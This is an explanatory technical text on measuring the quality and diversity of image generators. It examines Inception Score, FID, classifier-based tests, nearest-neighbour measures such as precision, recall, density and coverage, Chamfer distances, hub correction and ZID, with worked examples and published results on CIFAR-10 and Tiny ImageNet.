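The main evidence for the score comes from its inventors, Salimans and colleagues. They showed paid workers equal numbers of real CIFAR-10 photographs and GAN samples, and the workers classified 78.7 per cent correctly. When the researchers kept only the top 1 per cent of samples by IS, accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent, so the selected samples were somewhat more convincing. The researchers could tell real from generated images more than 95 per cent of the time. They recommended IS only as a "rough guide" for models trained by some other criterion.

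Barratt and Sharma would restrict the original score to ImageNet generators and use a classifier trained on the relevant dataset for everything else. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, real photographs should score close to 10, and the score would be easier to interpret. But *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* points out a drawback. If a classifier gives all cats the same label with certainty, the score stays the same even when all of a generator's cat images show the same cat. ImageNet's finer labels can reveal some of this lost variety, because a generator that draws only Persian cats will get fewer different cat labels than one that draws several breeds.

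Tiny ImageNet's classes match Inception's labels better than CIFAR-10's do, since Inception has a label for each of the 200. But Inception can still assign any of its other 800 labels, and the images are much smaller than the ones it was trained on, so a score of 200 is not a realistic target for Tiny ImageNet either.

### The arithmetic of a lost class

Among 50,000 samples from an unconditional generator with the right proportions, the number in any one class varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(50,000 × p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of that class. The consequences for the two datasets are very different:

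| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected samples per class | 5,000 | 250 |
| Standard deviation | 67 (1.3%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| Share of the data in one class | 10% | 0.5% |
| Ideal IS with every class present | 10 | 200 |
| Ideal IS with one class missing | 9 | 199 |
| Ideal IS with one class half as common as it should be | 9.83 | 199.85 |
| Shortfall in one class equal to three standard deviations | 4% | 19% |

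On CIFAR-10, losing a class would lower the ideal score by one point, several times the spread of 0.1 to 0.2 that Barratt and Sharma report between groups of real images. On Tiny ImageNet, the score would fall by half a per cent. That would be too small to notice, since the best Tiny ImageNet score in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* is 11.45 with a standard deviation of 0.15, or 1.3 per cent.

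Losing one class also changes FID much less on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If a class with share w disappears, the mean of the remaining images' features shifts by w/(1 − w) times the distance between the class's own mean and the original mean. FID squares this shift, which gives a factor of 1/81 for CIFAR-10 and about 1/39,600 for Tiny ImageNet. If losing a class added 1 point to FID this way on CIFAR-10, losing a class equally far from the mean would add only about 0.002 on Tiny ImageNet. The covariance part also changes very little when such a small class disappears. Chong and Forsyth's BigGAN scores varied by 0.05 between draws from the same generator, so nobody would notice the loss from the FID.

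A much better way to detect a missing class is to count how often a classifier trained on the dataset predicts each class. With a perfect classifier, the count for a missing class would fall from 5,000 to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 250 to zero on Tiny ImageNet. Even the smaller drop is about 16 standard deviations.

Classifier errors can hide a missing class. The small network that Oehri and colleagues tested misclassified about half of Tiny ImageNet's validation images. If its errors fell evenly on the other classes, a missing class would still receive about 126 of the 50,000 labels, which is obviously short of the expected 250. But errors tend to fall on similar classes, so a generator that produces no Labradors might still get plenty of "Labrador" labels from its golden retrievers. It is therefore better to compare the counts with the same classifier's counts on held-out photographs than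 with 250. Tiny ImageNet's validation set yields only about 50 labels per class, give or take 7, so the comparison is rather imprecise.

Having 200 classes also produces more false alarms. About nine classes should deviate by more than two standard deviations by chance, so a threshold of three or more standard deviations is safer. Measuring each Tiny ImageNet class as precisely as a CIFAR-10 class would take about 1.1 million samples.

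### Experiments with dropped and added classes

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* simulates the ideal case, in which each class has a single image and the classifier recognises it with certainty. The researchers removed classes at random, 1,000 times for each number of classes, and the score generally fell as they removed more.

With an imperfect classifier, losing a class can improve the score. Suppose Inception recognises nine of ten classes perfectly but divides its predictions for the tenth evenly among the other nine labels. The score is 9^0.9, or about 7.2, and it rises to 9 if the generator stops producing the tenth class. Something similar could happen on CIFAR-10, where *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* gives an average entropy of 2.14 for real trucks and 3.80 for real birds, equivalent to about 8 and 45 equally likely labels. A generator that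 produced fewer birds and more trucks would therefore get more confident predictions.

Niedermeier and colleagues tested FID on real photographs, using training images from half the classes as the reference set and test images in place of generated ones. They started with test images from the same classes, then repeatedly swapped one of these classes for one outside the reference set. With a good measure, the score should get steadily worse with each swap. FID rose almost linearly on CIFAR-100 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothes, but on CIFAR-10 it stopped rising after three swaps.

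The order of the classes probably explains this. CIFAR-10's labels are in alphabetical order, and if the researchers replaced the classes in that order, the test images changed as follows:

| Classes replaced | Classes among the test images | Vehicle classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer | 2 |
| 1 | automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog | 1 |
| 2 | bird, cat, deer, dog, frog | 0 |
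| 3 | cat, deer, dog, frog, horse | 0 |
| 4 | deer, dog, frog, horse, ship | 1 |
| 5 | dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | 2 |

The vehicles disappear and then return. By the last step, all the original classes have been replaced, with horses in place of deer and trucks in place of automobiles, but the balance of animals and vehicles is the same as at the start. FID compares only means and covariances, so it should change more when this balance changes than when one four-legged animal replaces another.

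In another test, Niedermeier and colleagues added classes without removing any. FID improved as they added back the missing real classes. They then added classes absent from the reference set, to imitate a generator inventing classes, and FID hardly changed on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. A generator could apparently fill half its output with the wrong kinds of objects without making its FID much worse.

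That conclusion is too strong for CIFAR-10. The five added classes, like the first five, are three animals and two vehicles, so the overall balance stays the same. The number of test images also rose from 5,000 to 10,000, which by the baselines in the previous section should lower the FID by about two points and hide part of any increase. Five unrelated classes, such as buildings or food, might well have raised the FID. The experiment does show that FID is poor at detecting invented classes that resemble the real ones, which are probably the kind a CIFAR-10 generator is most likely to invent.

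Niedermeier and colleagues also tested their own measure, which scores quality and diversity separately, and it responded as expected in both experiments. Measures of precision and recall, which separate the two in a similar way, had mixed results.

### When every class is present but the variety is gone

Counting labels can't detect a loss of variety within classes. *Multiclass non-Adversarial Image Synthesis with Application to Classification from Very Small Sample* (Winter and Weinshall, 2020) and *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) object to IS for the same reason.

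The clearest example comes from *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*. The researchers trained a variant of ACGAN, a GAN that learns with the help of a built-in classifier, on CIFAR-10. They measured the similarity of random pairs of samples within each class using MS-SSIM, which compares image structure at several scales. In the worst class the average similarity was 0.61, a sign of obvious collapse. When they reduced the classifier's weight in training to a tenth, the figure fell to 0.35, which they took to mean no obvious collapse. But both IS and their own AM Score, which uses a CIFAR-10 classifier and should be as low as possible, were better for the collapsed generator. After the change, IS fell from 7.41 to 7.19 and AM Score rose from 0.17 to 0.23.

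FID can detect this kind of collapse if it is widespread. The covariance of all the images is

C = Σ_c p(c) C_c + Σ_c p(c)(m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ,

where m_c and C_c are the mean and covariance of class c. The first part is the variation within classes, and the second is the variation between their means. If every class collapsed to a single typical image, the first part would vanish and the FID would rise sharply. If only one class collapsed, the first part would lose about a tenth of its total on CIFAR-10 and a two-hundredth on Tiny ImageNet, assuming that all classes vary equally.

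With many classes, a few can collapse without much effect on the overall score. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting GAN Generated Errors*, examined BigGAN's output for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found about a dozen that had collapsed completely. They used a sampling setting that trades variety for quality, so some of the collapse may come from the setting rather than the generator. A dozen classes are only 1.2 per cent of ImageNet, and the overall FID does not identify which ones collapsed.

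### FID for a single class

One remedy is to compute a separate FID for each class. This is feasible on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but Tiny ImageNet has only 500 per class, too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features.

A covariance matrix estimated from 500 lists of features has a rank of at most 499, because subtracting the mean removes one independent direction of variation. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 1,549 of the 2,048 directions. Real goldfish photographs surely vary in many of those directions, but the estimate can't include that variation. A class of 5,000 photographs has enough images for a full-rank matrix, unless some features never vary.

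The formula still returns a number for Tiny ImageNet, because a matrix without full rank can have a square root, but chance dominates the result. Going by Chen's baselines, two sets of 500 real photographs of the same class would probably score several tens of points against each other. Generating more images doesn't fix this, because the reference set still has only 500 photographs. The 50 validation photographs per class are even less useful.

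CIFAR-10's class scores are also noisy. With 5,000 images in each set, the baseline for the whole dataset should be about 10, by extrapolation. The baseline for a single class is probably somewhat lower because its images are more alike, and it will differ between classes. A raw FID of 12 for frogs and 15 for trucks therefore doesn't prove that the generator draws frogs better. Each class's FID should be compared with the score of real images from that class, in sets of the same size.

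Class scores also do not add up to the overall FID. Zhu and colleagues report that splitting ImageNet into two groups of 500 classes gives a much higher average FID than scoring the groups together, and they attribute the increase to mode collapse. Part of the increase must also come from having fewer images in each group. Errors in different classes can also cancel when the images are pooled, for example if some classes are too bright and others too dark.

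Combining related classes makes more sense for Tiny ImageNet. Five classes provide 2,500 training photographs, just enough for a full-rank covariance, and all the animals together provide about 30,000. KID can also be used on a single class, but with 500 photographs it will be imprecise.

### The same generators on both datasets

Several GANs from around 2020 have published scores on both datasets. They are no longer competitive, but they show how the same methods coped with more classes and larger images. *ContraGAN* (2020) compares ACGAN with ProjGAN, which gives the class label directly to the network that separates real from generated images, and with its own method, which also learns from comparisons between images. *Rebooting ACGAN* (2021) adds BigGAN and an improved ACGAN called ReACGAN. These are their FIDs:

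| Generator | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGAN | 11.1 | 61.5 | 26.4 |
| ProjGAN | 10.9 | 34.1 | 21.1 |
| ContraGAN | 10.2 | 30.3 | 19.4 |
| BigGAN | not given | 31.9 | 16.4 |
| ReACGAN | not given | 26.8 | 14.0 |

The first three generators are within a point of one another on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, ACGAN scores about twice as high as the others. A method that looks adequate with ten classes can therefore do badly with 200. ACGAN's CIFAR-10 figure comes from *ContraGAN* and its other two from *Rebooting ACGAN*, so the runs may differ in detail. The difference between the papers is small for the ContraGAN model, though, which scored 30.3 on Tiny ImageNet in one and 28.4 in the other.

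*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* reports a similar result. The researchers shrank Tiny ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and trained the same networks on both. Their ACGAN variant had an IS of 7.41 on CIFAR-10 and 7.28 on Tiny ImageNet, while their best method had 8.83 and 11.45. The best method's lead grew from 19 to 57 per cent, and the difference can't be due to resolution.

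### Class count, images per class or resolution?

ProjGAN's FID was three times as high on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Differences in the baseline FID between two sets of real images could explain a few points of that gap at most. The remaining possible causes are the number of classes, the number of images per class, the resolution and the photographs themselves, and the two datasets differ in all four.

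CIFAR-100 helps to separate them, since it has the same resolution and number of training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Mimicry's *Baselines*, the published scores of an open-source GAN library, cover both datasets, as well as a collection of celebrity faces (CelebA) at two resolutions:

| Generator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA, 64 pixels | CelebA, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
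| SNGAN | 16.8 | 22.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| cGAN-PD | 10.8 | 14.2 | not given | not given |
| SSGAN | 14.7 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| InfoMax-GAN | 15.1 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 9.5 |

FID was 25 to 51 per cent higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. cGAN-PD and ProjGAN use the same conditioning method and had almost the same score on CIFAR-10, but cGAN-PD scored 14.2 on CIFAR-100 and ProjGAN scored 34.1 on Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet both have 500 training images per class, so a shortage of images per class can't explain the difference between those last two scores.

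Resolution is a more likely explanation. Doubling the width and height of the CelebA faces multiplied the FID by between 1.7 and 2.5, and the increase from 14.2 to 34.1 is a factor of 2.4. This comparison is only suggestive, because faces are a much narrower subject and the two projects used different code. Tiny ImageNet's photographs may also be harder to generate because, unlike those the CIFAR labellers chose, they were not selected for a single prominent object.

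The number of classes can't fully explain the scores. Every generator in the earlier table with scores for both datasets did better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. ImageNet has about twelve times as many training images, and more in every class, which probably explains the better scores. Winter and Weinshall report that large class-conditional GANs lose their advantage over other methods as the training set shrinks. At 32 pixels, SNGAN scored 23.0 on ImageNet in Mimicry's tests, barely worse than on CIFAR-100, so the extra images may have offset the extra classes.

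Comparisons like these need scores computed from the same number of images. *Mimicry* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, reports an FID of 23.9 for SNGAN on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 real and 5,000 generated images, while the library's later documentation lists 16.8. That 7-point difference is larger than the difference between SNGAN's scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the later score used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, that would probably explain most of the difference.

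A cleaner experiment would train one generator design on several versions of Tiny ImageNet:

| Version | Classes | Images per class | Total images | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 |
| B | 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 32 × 32 |
| C | 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 64 × 64 |
| D | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 64 × 64 |

A and B differ only in resolution, and A and C only in the number of images. C and D have the same total number of images, so comparing them shows whether a small collection is harder to learn when it has many classes with few images of each. The 20 classes in D should be selected at random, and the selection repeated a few times, because 20 kinds of animal would be easier to learn than 20 unrelated objects. The total is the number of classes times the number of images per class, so the three can't all vary independently.

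Image size also complicates comparing A with B, because errors in fine detail are easier to detect in larger images. Shrinking A's samples to 32 by 32 pixels and scoring them against B's photographs would help show how much size matters. If they scored about as well as B's own samples, any gap between the original scores would come mainly from faults that are visible only at the larger size.

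## Measuring quality and diversity separately

FID is a symmetric score, so a poor result could mean too little variety, too much variety or poor quality. Chen moved the features of real photographs towards or away from their average and found that reducing the spread by 20 per cent gave almost the same FID as increasing it by 10 per cent.

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, added light noise to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and got an FID of 27.1 against the originals. When they reduced diversity by keeping only 5,000 of the noisy images, the FID rose to 29.6. Slightly stronger noise on the full set could have given the same score, so FID alone doesn't show whether a set of images is noisier or less diverse.

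### Classifier tests

Shmelkov and colleagues proposed two tests for class-conditional generators:

- GAN-train is the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real photographs.
- GAN-test is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real photographs and tested on generated images.

GAN-train falls if the samples lack variety, because a classifier trained on too few kinds of frog won't recognise new ones. It also falls if the samples are unrealistic or show the wrong class. GAN-test falls if the samples don't look like the requested class, but it doesn't measure variety.

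The two tests separated poor image quality from low diversity in the noise experiment. GAN-test was 95 per cent for both noisy sets, while GAN-train fell from 91 to 80 per cent when the researchers kept only 5,000 images. In another experiment, they replaced between 1 and 20 per cent of each image's pixels with random dots. GAN-test fell from 82 to 15 per cent as the damage increased, while GAN-train barely changed.

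"How good is my GAN?" scored four GANs and PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, on CIFAR-10. The generators were not trained on the 10,000 test photographs, so GAN-train measured accuracy on new images.

| Source of images | GAN-train (%) | GAN-test (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.8 | not applicable | 2.1 |
| SNGAN | 82.2 | 87.3 | 11.8 |
| WGAN-GP, large | 79.5 | 85.0 | 14.1 |
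| WGAN-GP, small | 76.1 | 80.7 | 15.0 |
| DCGAN | 65.0 | 58.2 | 35.6 |
| PixelCNN++ | 34.0 | 47.1 | 119.5 |

These generators are out of date, but their results show how to read GAN-train and GAN-test together. On CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ has a much higher GAN-test than GAN-train, which Shmelkov and colleagues take as a sign of low diversity. The gap is sharper on CIFAR-100, where it scored 27.5 on GAN-test and 4.8 on GAN-train. They describe its CIFAR-100 images as acceptable in quality but lacking diversity. "Acceptable" overstates the quality, since a classifier trained on real CIFAR-100 photographs gets 69.4 per cent of real test images right. Quality was also a problem on CIFAR-10, where the classifier failed to recognise more than half of the PixelCNN++ samples.

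A GAN-train score can also be expressed as the number of real photographs needed to train an equally accurate classifier. A classifier trained on 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images reached 80.9 per cent accuracy, and one trained on 10,000 reached 85.8 per cent. SNGAN's score of 82.2 per cent is therefore equivalent to training on roughly 6,000 real photographs. GAN-train stopped improving at about 15,000 to 20,000 generated samples for SNGAN and at about 5,000 for DCGAN.

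GAN-test seems to measure whether a sample matches its class more than whether it looks real. On CIFAR-100, the small WGAN-GP scored 4.3 per cent, against 59.4 for SNGAN. Yet when five people chose the more realistic of two images, they preferred SNGAN in only 274 of 500 comparisons, not a significant difference. Shmelkov and colleagues conclude that human judgement is too coarse. It is at least as likely that the WGAN-GP images looked about equally realistic but didn't show their intended classes.

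Such failures matter more with many classes. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, SNGAN and WGAN-GP had similar FIDs of 34.4 and 35.8. SNGAN scored 3 per cent on GAN-train and 12.9 on GAN-test, whereas WGAN-GP scored 0.1 on both, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The same tests would work on Tiny ImageNet, but the scores need to be compared with a classifier's accuracy when trained and tested on real photographs, because classifiers get many of those wrong too. Neither test works for an unconditional generator, because its samples have no labels.

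### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Measures based on nearest neighbours need no labels. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed measuring quality and diversity separately, as precision and recall. Most researchers now use the version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed replacing them with density and coverage, which are less sensitive to outliers.

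All four measures start by turning the images into points with a feature network. Call the real points x_1 to x_N and the generated points y_1 to y_M. Around each point, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, and call the balls B(x_i) and B(y_j). If 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then

precision = (1/M) Σ_j 1[y_j is in at least one B(x_i)]

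recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[x_i is in at least one B(y_j)]

density = (1/(kM)) Σ_j Σ_i 1[y_j is in B(x_i)]

coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[B(x_i) contains at least one y_j].

Precision is the share of samples that fall inside some real ball, and recall is the share of photographs that fall inside some generated ball. Density counts how many real balls each sample falls into, so it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain a sample.

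A small example with points on a line shows how they differ. Suppose that k is 1, the real points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the generated points are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 6. On a line, each ball is an interval:

| Real point | Distance to nearest real point | Ball | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | none |
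| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | none |
| 10 | 7 | 3 to 17 | 6 |

Every generated point is in a real ball, so precision is 1. The last column has seven entries, so density is 7/(1 × 4) = 1.75. Three of the five real balls contain a generated point, so coverage is 0.6. The generated balls run from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.8, 0.6 to 1.2 and 0.9 to 11.1. They contain every real point except 0, so recall is 0.8.

The generated point at 6 is a poor sample, since the nearest real point is 3 away. It counts as a good one only because the outlier at 10 has a large ball. The generated point also has a large ball, which contains four of the five real points. Without this sample, recall would drop from 0.8 to 0.2, while coverage would drop only from 0.6 to 0.4. Coverage is less sensitive to a stray sample because it uses only the balls around real points.

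### Neighbourhood size and feature network

There is no single standard value of k. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) uses 4, and other papers use 1, 3 or 5. The choice changes the scores a great deal, as Vashist and colleagues found when they compared 10,000 samples from a one-step ImageNet model with 10,000 photographs, using Inception features:

| k | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
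|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

Density hardly changes with k because its formula divides by k, but even a perfect generator's coverage rises with k. If there are as many samples as photographs and both come from the same distribution, each of the k images nearest to a photograph is equally likely to be real or generated. The photograph's ball contains no sample only if all k are real, which has a probability of about 1/2^k. A perfect generator's coverage should therefore be about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 for k = 1, 3 and 5.

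The one-step model has exactly these scores, so coverage can't distinguish its samples from new photographs, but recall can. With k = 1, real photographs had a recall of 0.52 against the reference set, compared with the model's 0.44. Precision, recall and coverage are hard to interpret without such a baseline, because even real photographs may score far below 1.

The scores also depend on the feature network. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* recommends a network with random weights for images very unlike ImageNet's, but that hardly applies to Tiny ImageNet. The number of images also needs to be held constant. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable with very large samples, although in theory it should approach 1 for a perfect generator.

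### The case against balls

Vashist and colleagues argue that the balls are too large and include points far from any real image. Their simplest example has five real points at the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The six generated points are the centre and the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees.

With k = 1, the ball around each real point has a radius of 1.18, the length of the pentagon's side. It contains the generated point at the centre and the two nearest generated corners, which are 0.66 away. Every generated point is therefore in at least one of these balls, and every ball contains a generated point, so precision and coverage are both 1. The ball around the generated centre point contains all five real points, so recall is also 1. Density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.5. The means and covariances also match, so the Fréchet distance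 is zero.

With hundreds of points along each outline, the balls would be small enough to tell the shapes apart. However, even 50,000 images are sparse in a 2,048-dimensional space, so the example is relevant to real features.

Vashist and colleagues also damaged 5,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, by compressing each one into a code, adding noise to the code and decoding it. They then compared the damaged images with the originals, using DINOv2 features and k = 3. The images became visibly worse as the noise increased, but precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and coverage fell only from 1.00 to 0.99.

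This result is less serious than it looks, because every damaged image has its own original in the reference set and probably stays inside that original's ball. Samples from a generator that doesn't copy have no matching original there. In another of the paper's tests, independent real photographs had a precision of only about 0.76 with k = 3, so a precision of 1.00 would be a reason to suspect copying. Density fell clearly, from 1.13 to 0.93, when the researchers repeated the damage test with ImageNet photographs and Inception features.

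They also object to recall. They compared 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real ImageNet photographs with a fixed reference set of 10,000. They expected a measure of diversity to improve as the photographs filled the space more densely, but recall went from 0.52 to 0.49 to 0.50. They blame oversized balls, which doesn't fit well with the fact that about half of the reference photographs were outside every ball. More likely, the balls shrink as images are added, so they cover about the same space in total.

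Whether recall should have risen is also debatable. All three sets came from the same source, and a score meant to describe a generator arguably shouldn't improve just because someone draws more samples from it. Coverage does improve with more samples, and by the counting argument above, it should rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.83 in the same test.

Recall failed more seriously in two other tests on real ImageNet photographs. When 100 of the 1,000 classes grew from 10 to 90 per cent of the images, recall rose from 0.71 to 0.74, even though the set had become much less balanced. When every image appeared five times, recall fell to zero, because each image's third-nearest neighbour was a copy of itself, so the ball around it had a radius of zero. Recall did fall, as it should, when the researchers removed whole classes.

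### Chamfer distances

Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls with plain distances, which they call Chamfer distances after a measure used to compare three-dimensional shapes. With one neighbour, the two measures are

Chamfer-Fidelity = (1/M) Σ_j min_i ‖y_j − x_i‖

Chamfer-Coverage = (1/N) Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − y_j‖.

Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a sample to the nearest photograph, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a photograph to the nearest sample. Lower is better for both. Both metrics can also use the average distance to the K nearest images instead of the distance to the nearest one.

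In the example on a line, Chamfer-Fidelity is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 3)/4 = 0.975, and the stray point at 6 contributes most of it. Chamfer-Coverage is (0.4 + 0.1 + 1.1 + 2.1 + 4)/5 = 1.54. For the pentagons, the two distances are about 0.72 and 0.66 instead of zero, so they correctly show that the shapes differ.

The measures have no cut-off, so a sample that gets worse always adds to the score if it moves farther from its nearest photograph. In the LAION test, Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0 as the damage increased. The measures also depend less on the number of neighbours. For the one-step ImageNet model, going from one neighbour to five raised Chamfer-Fidelity from 10.50 to 11.47 and precision from 0.52 to 0.87. Because each score is an average over images, it is easy to list the worst samples and the photographs the generator covers least well.

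Chamfer distances still depend on the feature network and the number of images. For the same real photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity was 10.65 with Inception features and 31.83 with the largest DINOv2 network. Chamfer-Coverage fell from 10.57 to 9.56 when the set of real photographs grew from 10,000 to 50,000, so a fair comparison of two generators needs the same number of samples from each. The distances also have no fixed target such as 1, and copies of the reference images would score a perfect zero.

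Neither score has a fixed target, so real photographs serve as a baseline. With 10,000 images on each side, real ImageNet photographs scored 10.59 for fidelity and 10.57 for coverage, where lower is better. The one-step model scored 10.50 and 10.65, so its samples were slightly closer to the reference photographs than new photographs were, but covered the reference set slightly less well. This would make sense for a generator that favours typical images. Vashist and colleagues ran no tests on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet and didn't compare Chamfer distances with human ratings.

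### Correcting for hub points

Nearest neighbours are less reliable in high-dimensional spaces because some points, called hubs, are close to an unusually large number of others. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains this with normally distributed points. In high dimensions, almost all of these points lie at a similar distance from the centre, and any two lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly nearer the centre is therefore slightly nearer to every other point.

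The effect is strong in CIFAR-10. Salvy and colleagues used Inception features to list the five nearest neighbours of every photograph. The most frequently listed 1 per cent of photographs appeared nine times as often as average, and 22 per cent never appeared. With DINOv2, the figures were 6.5 times and 14 per cent. Without hubs, they would be slightly above 2 times and below 1 per cent. A generated hub can fall into the balls around many real photographs and inflate coverage, while a good sample in a neglected region may not be counted.

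Their correction, GICDM, stretches the space where real images are crowded and shrinks it where they are sparse. If μ_i is the average distance from photograph i to its K nearest real neighbours, and μ̄ is the average of all the μ_i, each distance becomes

d_ij × μ̄ / √(μ_i μ_j).

The program repeats this ten times, until all photographs have nearly the same average distance to their neighbours. It then calculates a similar scaling factor for each sample from the photographs around it. If this factor differs too much from theirs, the sample counts towards neither quality nor coverage. The program checks this at two neighbourhood sizes, because a bad sample can pass at one size by coincidence.

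Salvy and colleagues tested the correction, GICDM, on 13 CIFAR-10 generators with 50,000 samples each, and compared the scores with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. The best quality measure was Clipped Density, from *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), which limits the size of the balls around real images and divides by the score of the real images. GICDM raised Clipped Density's correlation with human errors from 0.93 to 0.97 using DINOv2 features, and from 0.82 to 0.95 using the newer DINOv3. With only 13 generators, the DINOv2 improvement could easily be due to chance, but the DINOv3 one is more convincing. With Inception features, almost none of the measures correlated significantly with human errors.

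GICDM often made precision and ordinary density agree less with human judgments, which Salvy and colleagues attribute to outliers among the real images. They confirmed this by removing the limit on ball sizes from Clipped Density, after which GICDM no longer helped. GICDM should therefore be used only with measures that resist outliers.

The correction can also reverse a conclusion about diversity. Guidance is a sampling setting that makes images match their class more strongly but usually makes them less varied. When Salvy and colleagues turned it on for an ImageNet diffusion model, Clipped Coverage rose from 0.64 to 0.83, which would suggest more variety. With GICDM, it fell from 0.79 to 0.55, as expected.

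### Too little spread or too much

Chen's ZID compares how similar the images are within each set. Let U_x be the total similarity over all pairs of real images and U_y the total over all pairs of generated ones. With sets of equal size, the difference

D = U_x − U_y

is negative if the generated images resemble one another more than the real ones do. To judge whether D is unusually large, the program mixes the two sets, repeatedly reassigns the labels "real" and "generated" at random, and works out the mean and standard deviation of D under this shuffling. The standardised value is

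Z_D = (D − mean) / standard deviation.

A clearly negative Z_D means too little spread, as in mode collapse, and a clearly positive one means too much. A companion value, Z_W, uses a weighted sum of U_x and U_y instead of their difference. It detects changes such as a shift of the whole set.

ZID calculates both values with three definitions of similarity, which gives six numbers. For each number, it finds the probability of a value at least as extreme under a normal distribution. The overall score is −log q, where q is the smallest value of 6r_(i)/i, capped at 1, and r_(i) is the i-th smallest of the six probabilities. A higher score means a bigger difference. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the score shows how often chance alone would produce one as high.

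The signed readout uses only the three values of Z_D. It takes the sign shared by all the significant values, and is undefined if their signs conflict or if the difference could be due to chance.

The signs conflicted in two of Chen's three comparisons for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, each with 200 samples. With 5 sampling steps, the readout indicated too little spread. The conflicts occurred with 15 and 25 steps, although the overall score still showed that the samples differed from real photographs. The readout was clearer for an ImageNet diffusion model, indicating too much spread without guidance and too little with stronger guidance. The unguided samples included many unrealistic images, so their excess spread is not a sign of healthy diversity.

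Chen also altered real photographs' features from both datasets and checked how often each measure detected the change. This table gives the percentage of 300 trials, where 5 per cent would be chance:

| Change | Dataset | ZID | FID | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | CIFAR-10 | 97 | 8 | 96 | 68 | 18 |
| Spread reduced by 5% | Tiny ImageNet | 89 | 8 | 92 | 62 | 15 |
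| Random noise added | CIFAR-10 | 68 | 7 | 86 | 26 | 39 |
| Random noise added | Tiny ImageNet | 62 | 7 | 80 | 27 | 37 |
| 2 of 10 classes removed | CIFAR-10 | 85 | 93 | 6 | 10 | 86 |
| 100 of 200 classes removed | Tiny ImageNet | 80 | 94 | 5 | 28 | 33 |

Density is meant to measure quality, but it detected reduced variety very well, probably because samples closer to the middle of the data fall into more of the balls drawn around real samples. In Chen's test of a face generator, restricting the variety of the faces raised density from 0.96 to 1.94 while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22. A density well above 1 is therefore a warning of reduced variety rather than evidence of high quality.

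Coverage detected missing classes well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on Tiny ImageNet, even when half the classes were gone. These trials used only 200 images in each set, about one per Tiny ImageNet class, so coverage may do better with a normal sample size.

### Which pair to report

The best-supported measures for CIFAR-10 are Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, computed with GICDM, DINOv2 features and k = 5. Clipped Density agreed closely with human judgements of 13 generators trained on this dataset. There is less evidence for Clipped Coverage, but it was the only coverage measure that responded correctly when Salvy and colleagues gradually replaced good CIFAR-10 samples with bad ones. Both measures have an ideal score of about 1, so they are easier to interpret than raw distances.

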